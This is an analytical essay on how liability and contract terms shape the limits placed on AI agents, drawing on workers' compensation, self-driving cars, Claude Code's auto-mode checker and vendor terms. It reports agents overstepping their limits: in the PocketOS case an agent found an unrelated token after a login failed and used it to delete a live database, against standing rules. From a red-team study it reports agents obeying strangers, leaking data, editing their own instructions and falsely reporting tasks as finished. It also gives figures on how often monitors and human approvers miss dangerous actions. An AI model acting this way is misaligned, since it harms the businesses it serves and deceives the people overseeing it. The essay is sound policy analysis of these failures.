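An American worker hurt in a factory in 1900 could win compensation only by proving that the employer had been negligent. Even a negligent employer could avoid paying by showing that the worker had accepted the risk, that a colleague had caused the accident or that the worker had also been careless. Between 1911 and 1921, 43 states replaced this system with workers' compensation, under which employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault. *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) estimates that a family that lost its wage earner could previously expect about half a year's earnings. Under the new laws, payments were worth roughly two to eight years' earnings in most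 states.

Reformers expected workplaces to become safer, and some did. The economist James Chelius studied death certificates from 26 states for 1900 to 1940 and found that deaths in machinery accidents fell where states had adopted the new laws. Another economist, Buffum, reanalyzed the same data and reproduced the fall, but in some versions of the analysis it was smaller and might have been due to chance.

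In coal mining, Fishback found that workers' compensation was associated with a 28% higher death rate. The study compared 23 coal states from 1903 to 1930 and controlled for safety regulations, coal prices, strikes and the use of cutting machines. Buffum used a slightly different sample and found a 19% higher rate. Better reporting of deaths might explain some of the increase, though deaths are hard to hide under any system.

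Preventing an accident cost a factory owner less than a mine owner. A factory owner could bolt a guard over a blade, and a foreman could see 60 workers in a couple of hours or watch the floor from a catwalk. A mine foreman might need a whole day to walk to 60 men, each in a separate chamber far underground. Roof falls were the usual cause of death in mines, and the miner was best placed to prevent them because he could stop loading coal and put up another prop. But the mine paid him by the ton, and once he could count on compensation, he had less reason to stop. Mine owners introduced first-aid teams and safety training, which lowered their insurance premiums, but they didn't hire enough supervisors to check every chamber because paying for the extra injuries was cheaper.

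This is an example of the gating inequality, and it is evidence against the claim that whoever pays will impose the strictest limits. The mine owners paid more than before and still left the dangerous decisions to the miners. Fishback and Kantor argue that the miners were no worse off, since they had chosen to trade some safety for higher earnings. That argument doesn't apply when the injured person is a stranger who made no such choice.

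Evidence from the 1980s is more favourable to liability. Moore and Viscusi (1989) combined a 1982 household survey with new federal figures on deaths by occupation, and estimated that fatality rates would rise by more than 20% without workers' compensation. In their model, higher benefits raise employers' premiums, and the resulting pressure to improve safety outweighs any added carelessness among workers. The 20% is a projection from differences in benefits, because no state abolished its system. According to Fishback and Kantor, most modern studies of less serious injuries find that injury rates rise when benefits become more generous, possibly because workers report more injuries. Deaths may follow a different pattern because employers have more reason to prevent them and workers are unlikely to take risks to collect a death benefit.

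Insurance can remove the incentive to prevent accidents, because an employer who pays a flat premium saves nothing by preventing one. To keep the incentive, the premium has to depend on the firm's own accident record, which is called experience rating. In *Workers' Compensation Insurance, Experience-Rating, and Occupational Injuries*, Ruser (1985) models the effect of higher benefits on injury rates and finds that it is smaller in firms whose premiums follow their accident records more closely, which tend to be large firms.

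Makowsky and Bacon (2023), in *The Wages of Irregular Tasks*, found signs that some American employers lower their premiums by listing workers under safer job titles than their work warrants, which does not make the work any safer. Ruser and Butler (2009), in *The Economics of Occupational Safety and Health*, review the field and report broad agreement that firms and workers respond to financial incentives, sometimes in ways that make work more dangerous.

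### Hospitals when liability shrank

Medical malpractice provides the reverse test, because several American states have reduced liability by capping what a patient can recover for pain and suffering and other non-financial harm. Doctors and hospitals there pay less for the same mistake. If liability had been keeping them careful, patients should have come to more harm after the caps.

For a long time, researchers found little sign of such an effect. Black and Zabinski (2015) described the earlier results as weak and often null. Frakes and Jena (2014), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, were surprised by how little evidence there was, since people so often defend malpractice law as a deterrent. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, then found that certain kinds of preventable, non-fatal harm in hospitals did rise after five states adopted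 caps. A review on Jotwell, where law professors discuss new scholarship, lists the states as Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas.

That result supports the idea that liability deters harm, but it comes from a few states and a subset of injuries. A cap also removes only part of the liability, since patients can still claim lost earnings and medical costs. The change may barely affect an insured hospital, and doctors have professional and personal reasons to avoid hurting patients whatever the law says. Small effects in hospitals therefore don't rule out larger ones where a company bears the whole loss and has little else to restrain it.

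### Cars that drive themselves

Nearly a dozen studies have produced mixed evidence on whether liability makes drivers more careful, according to Jotwell. Drivers have insurance, and they already have a strong reason to avoid a crash because they could be hurt. A company that writes driving software doesn't face that danger, so liability could matter more to it.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deliberately moves responsibility to companies by requiring each self-driving car to have an authorised self-driving entity, a company that answers to the regulator for how the car drives. While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge, can't be prosecuted for the way it drives. Regulators can fine the company or suspend its authorisation, and the company commits an offence if it hides safety information. Under a separate 2018 Act, the car's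 insurer compensates the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer.

In principle, this gives one company both the motive and the means to prevent accidents, since it controls the software and can limit the roads, speeds and weather in which the system works. The car can also hand responsibility back by asking the person to take over. A company that feared liability might make the car ask early and often, as a software firm might make an AI agent ask for approval. The Act addresses this by requiring that the person get enough time to respond, and that the car cope safely if they don't. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so there are no accident figures yet to judge it by.

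In *Benavides v. Tesla*, an American jury had to divide the blame after a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. A Tesla driver had switched on Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road. He bent down to look for his phone, and the car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The plaintiffs argued, among other things, that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads for which it was not designed. Tesla could have built that limit into the software, but the driver could only have kept to it by choosing not to switch Autopilot on.

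In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on the driver and 33% on Tesla, and set compensation at $129 million. Tesla's share was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

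A carmaker that pays one-third of the compensation has a financial reason to add a safeguard only if it prevents harm worth at least three times the safeguard's cost. Punitive damages raised what Tesla owed to nearly twice the victims' whole loss, which more than makes up for that weak incentive. But juries award them only for especially bad conduct, and a company can't predict whether it will have to pay them. Tesla had already tightened its limits before the verdict. In December 2023, after an investigation by the federal road-safety regulator, it recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings for inattentive drivers.

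Waymo, a sister company of Google, has nobody to share the blame with, because it develops the driving system and runs the taxis, and the passenger has no controls to misuse. By its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). One would expect this of a firm that bears its own losses, but also of one that needs permits from state regulators and the trust of passengers, so the crash figures can't show which motive is responsible.

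In November 2026 several Waymo cars drove into a construction closure in California, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing collided, so there was little for anyone to sue over. A California regulator still barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. The order applied only in California, but Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the whole country, for the second time that year, while its cars kept running on city streets. Fear of a later lawsuit may have contributed to that decision, as may the wish to avoid similar orders in other states. The regulator had imposed a limit within days, whereas a damages claim could have led to one only after somebody was injured.

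### How far agents resemble these cases

Liability worked best in the factories, where the employer who paid for accidents could cheaply fit guards to the machines and watch the people using them. Some work by AI agents is similar. A deployer can set one spending limit for 1,000 purchasing agents at once, and software can log every order they place, which allows closer monitoring than a factory foreman could manage. Other work is more like mining. When an agent spends hours repairing a company's software, the danger depends on details that change from minute to minute, and a manager would have to follow all of them to catch every bad step. A liable deployer may simply pay for the accidents, as the mine owners did, or it may withdraw the agent from that kind of work if the accidents are expensive enough.

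The chip card rule depended on everyone knowing which equipment would stop a counterfeit. A rule for agents could name a few controls that are just as easy to check, such as an approval step for payments above a set amount. But agents fail in more ways than cards do, and firms would have the same reason as American shops to install only what the rule named. Losses could then move to tasks the rule left out, much as fraud moved online. For example, an approval step for payments wouldn't stop an agent from deleting files.

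Proving what happened will often be difficult. The American cash machine rule worked partly because the bank, which had the records, also had to prove what had happened. A company that runs an agent usually holds the logs of the agent's actions, while an outsider harmed by the agent may be in the position of the British customer, who could not show that the bank's computer was wrong. Unless the law makes the company produce its records, or presumes fault when it can't, the chance of having to pay may be too small to change what the company allows the agent to do.

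Waymo builds its system, runs it and answers for the harm it causes. A developer that sells its own finished agent and runs it on its own computers can take the same position, but it controls less than Waymo does because the customer usually decides which accounts and files to connect. Most agents involve several firms, as American card payments do. The card networks wrote rules that left them with almost none of the fraud losses, and a developer with enough bargaining power could try to write contracts that shift losses to others in the same way.

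## Which limits each party is able to impose

The developer, deployer and user of an AI agent share control with the websites and banks it deals with, and none of them can impose every limit. American shops were in a similar position in 2015, when they could buy chip terminals but couldn't make customers enter a PIN, because the card networks decided that. A party that has to pay for a mistake may also know too little about the others' systems to put its own limits in the right place.

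### Developers

A developer can train a model to be less likely to delete things unasked, which changes its behaviour for every customer at once, but training can't rule the behaviour out. The developer also chooses the default settings of its own agents. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also makes a programming agent called Claude Code, which by default used to ask the user to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that auto mode would be the default for individual and team subscribers from 14 August. In auto mode, a separate AI model checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

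If the agent sends its requests to a model on the developer's computers, the developer can also monitor those requests and stop the agent by suspending the account. But suspension doesn't cancel any passwords the agent was using or reverse what it has already done.

A developer usually doesn't know what a credential, such as a password or an access token, gives access to. The command to delete a test database can look the same as the command to delete the live one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists treating something as test-only when other people depend on it among the common honest mistakes agents make. By default, auto mode's automated check treats only the code project the user is working in as trusted, and the customer has to specify which other servers and accounts belong to the company.

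The check can also misjudge what the user wanted. Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which an agent went further than its user intended, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, one user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, which isn't permission to overwrite the project's history.

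Anthropic could make the check stricter, for example by using only its fast first stage. That stage alone missed only 6.6% of the 52 actions, but it also blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones, compared with 0.4% for the full check. The developer can measure this trade-off between safety and interruption across all its customers, but it has to pick one default for businesses with very different amounts to lose.

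### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model themselves. Their requests don't pass through the developer's machines, so the developer can't monitor them, suspend a user or change a default. The developer can release a safer version, but it can't recall the old copies or make anyone switch. A licence may forbid certain uses, though the developer will seldom find out about a breach.

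Safety training may not last either, because anyone who has the weights can train the model further and weaken its tendency to refuse. The developer's last dependable control is the decision to publish the weights. If a court made the developer pay for harm that occurred after publication, it could respond only in its next release, by training the model differently, testing it for longer or keeping the weights private.

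Many businesses rent an openly released model from a cloud host, which can monitor requests and cut off a customer much as a developer can. A business that runs the model on its own machines has no such supervision, and it can also retrain the model, which most customers of a hosted model cannot do.

### Deployers

The deployer decides what the agent can access. The firm that supplies the hotel's purchasing agent can set spending limits and approval rules, give the agent a credential that reads stock records but can't change them, and keep backups that the agent can't touch. These limits hold whatever text the model produces.

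Written rules are much weaker. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which 20 researchers tried to make a group of agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, a chat server and almost unrestricted use of their cloud machines. Some ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and others on Kimi K2.5, a model with openly released weights. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and used up computing resources. They could also edit the files that held their operating instructions, including their owners' rules.

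The researchers were looking for failures and had left most restrictions off, so the study doesn't measure how often failures happen in ordinary use. But it describes ways a deployer can guard against them. Each agent ran on an isolated machine, and its owner could grant access to one service at a time, such as permission to read a calendar but not change it. The same software on a personal computer would have had access to all the files and passwords there by default.

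A deployer that rents a hosted model can't retrain it. If the model tends to respond to a login error by looking for another password, the deployer can hide the passwords or change supplier, but it can't remove the tendency. The deployer also has to check the agent's work rather than rely on the agent's own account. Shapira and colleagues recorded several cases in which an agent reported a task as finished when the state of the machine contradicted the report. One agent had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its email program to protect a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone. A deployer with access to the machine can discover such false reports, but a user who sees only the agent's message probably can't.

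### Users and the approve button

Users control what they ask for and, where the agent stops for permission, what they allow. Anthropic's figures suggest that many users don't read permission requests closely. Claude Code users accepted 93% of these requests in the company's earlier 2026 account of auto mode, and 97% by August. Most requests are for harmless commands, so a high acceptance rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the whole plans that the agent presented for approval. They presumably read plans more closely, although they may also reject a safe plan because they want something else.

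Anthropic tested attention more directly by paying 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with an agent. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had lasted.

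Adding a person to the automated check would have helped very little. The testers refused only six commands that the check let through, so the testers and the check together would have caught 943 of 1,053, or 89.6%.

These testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than a programmer whose company's data was at stake. Anthropic also benefits commercially when customers let its agents run for longer. Its evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode, 2.4% did. However, an AI model did the grading, and people who choose manual approval may be doing different work.

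Many users turn the permission requests off. According to Anthropic, 62% had at some point used a mode that skips permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips checks. As of June 2026, nearly half of command-line users had written standing rules that let the agent run a type of command without asking, and almost all of those users had at least one rule broad enough to allow practically anything.

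Users let AI agents do more without approval as they gain experience. New users approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%, according to *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a Resilient Cyber newsletter article on Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic attributes the increase partly to growing trust and partly to users adjusting the settings to suit themselves. It also found that experienced users interrupted the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%. Some of them therefore seem to have replaced approval in advance with watching the work and stepping in, which is a reasonable way to supervise work that can be undone.

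These numbers change the value of the hotel's approval step. The earlier example assumed that the step would stop three out of four intrusions and prevent $15,000 of expected harm a year. A manager who caught only 13.6% of intrusions would prevent $2,720, far less than the $9,000 the step costs. An automated check that caught 89% would prevent $17,800. The manager might well do better than the testers, because a request to log in somewhere new is rare and looks unusual. That advantage disappears if the software firm also asks the manager to approve every routine purchase, such as soap.

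### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database, which was hosted on Railway, a cloud provider. The agent was made by Cursor, a programming tools company, and ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The two first-hand accounts are by people with an interest in defending their own companies. PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and a Railway employee, Abdelwahab, wrote *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

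The agent was doing a routine task in a test copy of the system when a credential failed to match. It searched for another and found a Railway access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web addresses. The agent used it to delete a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live data. The deletion took nine seconds and seemed to have also removed the backups that Railway kept with the volume.

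Anthropic controlled the model's training, but that training hadn't made the model follow instructions reliably. According to Crane, Cursor's general rules and PocketOS's project rules both prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unasked. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken. A model's explanation after the fact is poor evidence of why it acted, but Crane says the listed rules match the ones in force. Anthropic says Claude Code's automated check should block an agent in a very similar case, where it meets a login error and searches for other tokens. But PocketOS was using Cursor's agent, so it depended on Cursor's safeguards.

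Cursor advertised guardrails that could stop commands from destroying live systems, and they didn't stop this one. Cursor could have recognized the command as a deletion because it contained the word "volumeDelete", but it couldn't have determined from the volume's identification number whether the data was live.

Railway controlled what the token could do and how quickly a deletion took effect. Customers who deleted something on its website had 48 hours to undo it, but the same deletion made through the API, the channel programs use to send commands, was immediate and required no confirmation. Crane complained that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that Railway hadn't made the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

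PocketOS had left that token where the agent could read it. Crane says the company would never have stored it if anyone had known how much access it gave, which is believable. But the newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old, and the company could have kept a more recent copy elsewhere without knowing anything about Railway's tokens.

On the Saturday, drivers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway's chief executive restored the data on Sunday evening from separate disaster backups, according to The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds*. The article reported that a three-month gap remained, but Railway said the customer had all its data back. PocketOS and its customers bore the immediate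 loss, a weekend of disruption and emergency work. Crane had contacted a lawyer. Neither Anthropic nor Cursor had commented publicly when the article appeared.

Railway changed its API within days so that customers have 48 hours to undo any deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* describes Railway's explanation as accepting some of the blame. The delay would have made this deletion recoverable whatever the model did, and Railway's website already had it. Railway was arguably the least-cost avoider for this harm, although it neither built nor deployed the agent. It made the change after a very public complaint, without a court order.

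### Websites and banks that refuse agents

Railway dealt with the agent without knowing it was one, but other companies are trying to keep agents out. In October 2026, CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported that banks had detected personal AI agents in customers' accounts. JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, moved to block outside agents from operating accounts directly. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors on 13 October that unrestricted access would put customers and the bank at unacceptable risk (Faridi, 2026, *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts*).

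JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of Use* now include a section of notices about AI agents. They also state that a company, by accessing account data through the bank's systems, agrees to indemnify the bank for losses from a data breach at that company or at anyone it shared the data with. This applies even if the company's agreement with the customer says otherwise. A firm that offers an agent for managing money could therefore owe Chase for a leak at one of its suppliers.

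By late November, Citi and Bank of America had also tightened their access rules, and both banks and JPMorgan warned customers that they could be liable for an agent's mistakes, according to *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (Hindustan Times, 2026). Wells Fargo's new terms treat an agent's instructions as the customer's own, according to *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026).

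A bank can refuse a login, limit a transfer or ask the customer to confirm a payment by phone, all without the developer's help. But it can't see the instruction behind a payment, and it may not recognise an agent that uses the customer's own password and browser.

Amazon has had trouble blocking an agent that can shop for users of Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products weren't welcome in the store. Perplexity declined to give the agent a label that would have let Amazon identify and block it, according to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Amazon tried technical blocks and a formal demand to stop, and in November 2025 it sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

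In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon customers' accounts while the case went on. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused the order before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026) and cancelled it on 4 August. The August decision was the first federal appeals ruling on how the federal hacking law (CFAA) applies to such agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

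The decision depended on how Comet works, which *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains in detail. The browser runs on the shopper's own computer and fetches Amazon's pages itself. The agent sends pictures of the screen to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The law punishes a person who gains access without permission, and the judges held that the user is the person gaining access and the agent is a tool. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people criminals for shopping with an AI browser.

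The ruling is narrow. A court might treat an agent differently if it contacted Amazon from its developer's own servers, and this court left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the agent's actions under other kinds of law. Amazon may still restrict its customers through its terms of service. McCarthy welcomed the decision in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), but the law professor Eric Goldman, whose blog published the article, asked where it leaves users if Perplexity is not liable, since Amazon might pursue them instead.

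Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision had weakened site owners' power to set terms for potentially destructive agents (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case has gone back to the district court, and the appeals ruling leaves Comet free to shop on Amazon in the meantime. Amazon can still use technical blocks, but only against agents it can recognise, and Perplexity's design choices affect how easily Amazon can recognise Comet.

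The table sets out what each party is able to do, whether or not it has any reason to do it.

| Gate | Developer that hosts its model | Developer after releasing the weights | Deployer | User | Outside website or bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the model's tendencies | Yes, by retraining | Only in new versions | Only if it has the weights | No | No |
| Withhold tools or credentials | In its own agent products | No | Yes | For accounts the user controls | Can refuse or narrow access to its own systems |
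| Limit spending | In its own agent products | No | Yes | Sometimes, through a bank or card | On its own accounts |
| Require human approval | As a default in its own products | No | Yes | Can answer requests, and often switch them off | Can ask its customer to confirm |
| Block one risky action | Yes, with automated checks | No | Yes, with rules or checks | If the user notices in time | On its own systems |
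| Stop the agent mid-task | Yes, by cutting off the model | No | Yes | Yes, while watching | Can shut out an agent it recognises |
| Make mistakes reversible | Rarely | No | Yes, with backups | With the user's own backups | Often, by delaying deletions or payments |

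## How contract terms move losses to customers and users

Deployers control most of the limits on an agent's permissions, and the contracts they accept usually leave them with most of the losses too. An AI company with thousands of customers can't negotiate with each of them, so it publishes standard terms that customers accept by signing up. Under these terms, the company typically makes the customer responsible for what the agent does, declines to promise that the product will work well, caps what it can owe, and has the customer agree to cover claims from third parties.

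The same agent can come with different terms. Anthropic applies its consumer terms to people who use Claude Code through a Free, Pro or Max plan, and its commercial terms to those who use it through the API or a Team or Enterprise plan. If Claude Code deleted a database, a freelancer on a Pro plan could have quite different rights against Anthropic from an employee of a large firm on an Enterprise plan.

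### Responsibility for what the agent does

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, include a section on agents, among them a product called dots. The section makes users responsible for the actions an agent takes and the content it shares on their behalf. Users must also supervise the agent in a way that suits the task and its possible consequences, which includes setting limits and reviewing what it does. If the agent shops for them, they are responsible for the transactions and must monitor their accounts. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded these duties as new on 30 September.

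Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in effect since 8 October of that year, make users responsible for all "Actions", meaning things Claude does for them, such as changing files or operating other software. Users accept that an action may not turn out as they intended, and agree that they shouldn't rely on one without checking it. Checking is reasonable advice for an answer, but it comes too late for a deleted file unless the user made the agent ask first.

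Docker (2026), which sells tools for building software and running it in isolation, goes further in its subscription agreement of 26 August. The customer is solely responsible for an agent's actions, as if the customer had performed them, even if nobody could have foreseen them. The customer also decides which files and network addresses the agent can reach, and looks after the passwords and keys. For its AI features, Docker counts an AI agent as one of the customer's users, which makes the customer responsible for its conduct. Eighteen months earlier, Docker (2025) used milder wording for its AI assistant, Gordon. Customers were responsible for their use of the assistant's actions, including judging whether those actions suited their purpose.

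Teradata's *Service Specific Terms for Artificial Intelligence Features* shift responsibility in a more practical way. The data analytics company warns that its AI may use every permission and credential the customer provides, and makes the customer responsible for limiting that access to what the task needs. Such a warning might have helped PocketOS, where nobody knew how much access its token gave.

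Clauses that shift losses to a customer give it a reason to limit what its AI agents can do only if someone there has read them. A customer that accepts the terms without reading them still bears the same losses.

### Products sold "as is"

A warranty is a seller's promise about the quality of its product. Without one, a customer whose agent does a task badly may have no claim for breach of contract, because the seller never promised that the agent would do it well.

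Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* provide the product "as is" and disclaim any promise that it is accurate or free of errors. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement for business customers, which a newer version replaced on 1 January 2026, offered slightly more by promising that its services would match their documentation in all material respects. A customer could have relied on that promise if a documented approval step didn't work, but not if the step worked and the agent made a mistake that the step didn't cover.

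Software companies make firmer promises about things they can measure. Splunk (2026), a Cisco company that sells software for monitoring computer systems, gives customers credits if its cloud platform is down for longer than the agreement allows. These credits compensate for outages, not for mistakes an agent makes while online, such as ordering 4,000 towels.

In 2025, Docker's terms for Gordon barred customers from using it if the law where they were based wouldn't enforce Docker's disclaimers. The terms also let Docker cut off those customers' access.

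### What a cap does to the developer's incentive

Caps on liability to consumers are low. Anthropic limits what it can owe a consumer to the greater of $100 or the last six months' fees, so someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120. OpenAI's *Terms of Use*, in effect since 1 January 2026, set the limit at the greater of $100 or twelve months' fees, so the same person could recover up to $240.

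Anthropic and Docker both cap their liability to business customers at twelve months' fees. OpenAI's May 2025 terms set the same cap, and the January 2026 version keeps it, according to an automated summary in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*. For beta services, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit liability to twelve months' fees or $1,000, whichever is smaller.

Go back to the approval step that costs $9,000 a year and lowers the chance of a $1,000,000 intrusion from 2% to 0.5%. Suppose the software firm pays the developer $12,000 a year for the model. After an intrusion, the firm compensates the other hotels and then claims the money from the developer, which owes at most $12,000. The step makes that payment 1.5 percentage points less likely, so it saves the developer

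1.5% × $12,000 = $180 a year

The developer won't spend $9,000 on a step that saves it $180, or only $15 if the model is still in beta. The step would pay for itself only if the liability cap were at least $600,000, which is 50 years' fees.

The customer would probably recover less than $180, because Anthropic's terms exclude whole categories of loss before the cap applies, including lost data, lost revenue and the cost of buying substitutes. If a business on these terms lost its bookings the way PocketOS did, most of its loss would be excluded. The limits apply to claims for negligence and strict product liability as well as breach of contract, as far as the law permits.

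How much a company pays also depends on whether customers make claims. Under OpenAI's consumer terms, most disputes go to private arbitration, and customers can't bring class actions. They can still use a small claims court, and they can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account. But few people will start any kind of case to recover $240. This lowers q, the probability in the gating inequality that the company actually pays, in addition to the effect of the cap.

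### Claims from people who never signed

A cap binds only the customer who agreed to it. The second hotel, which lost its delivery, never accepted any terms, so it can still sue the developer for everything it lost. If the other hotels could always recover their $1,000,000 from the developer, the approval step would again be worth $15,000 a year to the developer.

Companies pass this exposure to customers and users through indemnities. When a third party sues Docker over anything an agent did on a customer's behalf, the customer has to defend the case and pay the damages and legal costs. This includes anything the agent did inside the sandbox, the isolated environment Docker supplies, with no exception for a fault in the sandbox. Anthropic asks individual users to cover losses arising from their use of its services or from Claude's actions. OpenAI's consumer terms require an indemnity only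 from businesses and organisations.

Anthropic asks less of its commercial customers. They cover claims related to the data and instructions they provide, or to use that breaks Anthropic's policies, but they don't pay to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own violations of law. A freelancer on a Pro plan therefore promises to cover more than a multinational does under the commercial terms. The commercial wording is still open to dispute, because almost everything an agent does follows from some instruction. A court would have to decide whether an intrusion that nobody asked for is "related to" the request to buy towels.

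Under its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI required business customers to cover third-party claims related to their own applications, which would include a hotel purchasing agent built on OpenAI's model.

What customers get in return is much narrower, as the table shows.

| Terms | Vendor's liability cap | Claims the vendor covers | Claims the customer covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumer, 1 January 2026 | Twelve months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | None | Claims arising from use, for businesses only |
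| OpenAI, business, May 2025 (since replaced) | Twelve months' fees | Intellectual property | Its applications, its content and breaches of the agreement |
| Anthropic, consumer, 8 October 2025 | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | None | Anything arising from use, including Claude's actions |
| Anthropic, commercial, undated | Twelve months' fees | Intellectual property | Its inputs and breaches of Anthropic's policies |
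| Docker, 26 August 2026 | Twelve months' fees | US patents and copyright | Anything an agent does for it |

Anthropic's terms exempt indemnities from the liability cap, whether Anthropic or the customer owes them, and OpenAI's terms did the same in May 2025. Docker caps only its own liability. A software firm that can recover no more than $12,000 from its supplier may therefore owe that supplier the full $1,000,000 if the other hotels sue the supplier first. The firm may have a similar indemnity from the hotel whose manager typed "stock up for the summer", in which case that hotel would owe the money.

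An indemnity can preserve the incentive to require approval. If the software firm can pay the indemnity, adding the approval step saves the developer nothing but saves the firm $15,000. The firm configures the agent and can add the step for $9,000, so it should. The indemnity works well for limits on logins and spending because the firm that bears the loss can set those limits. It works badly when the best remedy is to retrain the model so that it stops looking for other passwords after a failed login. Only the developer of a hosted model can do that, and the indemnity removes most of its financial reason to do so.

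### The vendors' case for these terms

AI companies have a respectable argument for these terms. Anthropic calls the limits on its liability "an essential basis of the bargain" with commercial customers, and tells consumers that it wouldn't offer them the service without such limits.

If the developer had to bear the whole risk of intrusion, it would have to charge $32,000 for a service that now costs $12,000, because the expected loss without the approval step is $20,000 a year. With the step in place, it could charge $17,000. If the developer couldn't tell which customers used the step, it would have to charge them all a price in between. Careful hotels would then subsidise careless ones, and a hotel whose agent only drafts orders would pay towards break-ins its agent can't commit. The cap keeps the price low and leaves each customer to decide how much risk to take.

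The customer also knows things the vendor doesn't. Docker can supply a sandbox, but it doesn't know which of a customer's folders contain payroll data. If the customer is the least-cost avoider of badly chosen permissions, a clause that makes it pay for the resulting losses is convenient for the vendor and also efficient.

The clauses cover much more than permissions. Docker leaves customers with the consequences of actions that nobody could foresee, though customers can limit even those to some extent, since a spending limit works whatever the agent buys. It is harder to justify leaving customers with third-party claims caused by a flaw in Docker's own sandbox, as the indemnity does, because Docker can find and repair the flaw far more cheaply than they can.

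Oversight duties have a similar weakness. OpenAI's users agree to review what their agents do, but most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command. A duty to review puts the loss on users who technically could have prevented it but would probably have approved the action that caused it.

It is also hard to know whether customers prefer low prices with low caps, because most of them are offered only low caps. If many customers would pay the full cost of more protection, some developer would probably sell a more expensive plan with a higher cap. But customers can't judge what a higher cap is worth if they can't estimate how often an agent will cause a rare disaster.

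### Terms that reward customers for keeping gates on

OpenAI generally indemnifies API and ChatGPT Enterprise customers against claims that the model's output infringes copyright. The indemnity doesn't apply if the customer, or anyone using the customer's product, disabled, ignored or failed to use relevant citation, filtering or safety features. In May 2025, OpenAI exempted this indemnity from its liability cap, so a customer that switched off a relevant filter could lose unlimited cover.

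A developer could do the same for agents' actions by agreeing to pay for intrusions as long as the approval step stayed on. A software firm might have to pay for only half of all intrusions, because many victims never find out whose agent was responsible.

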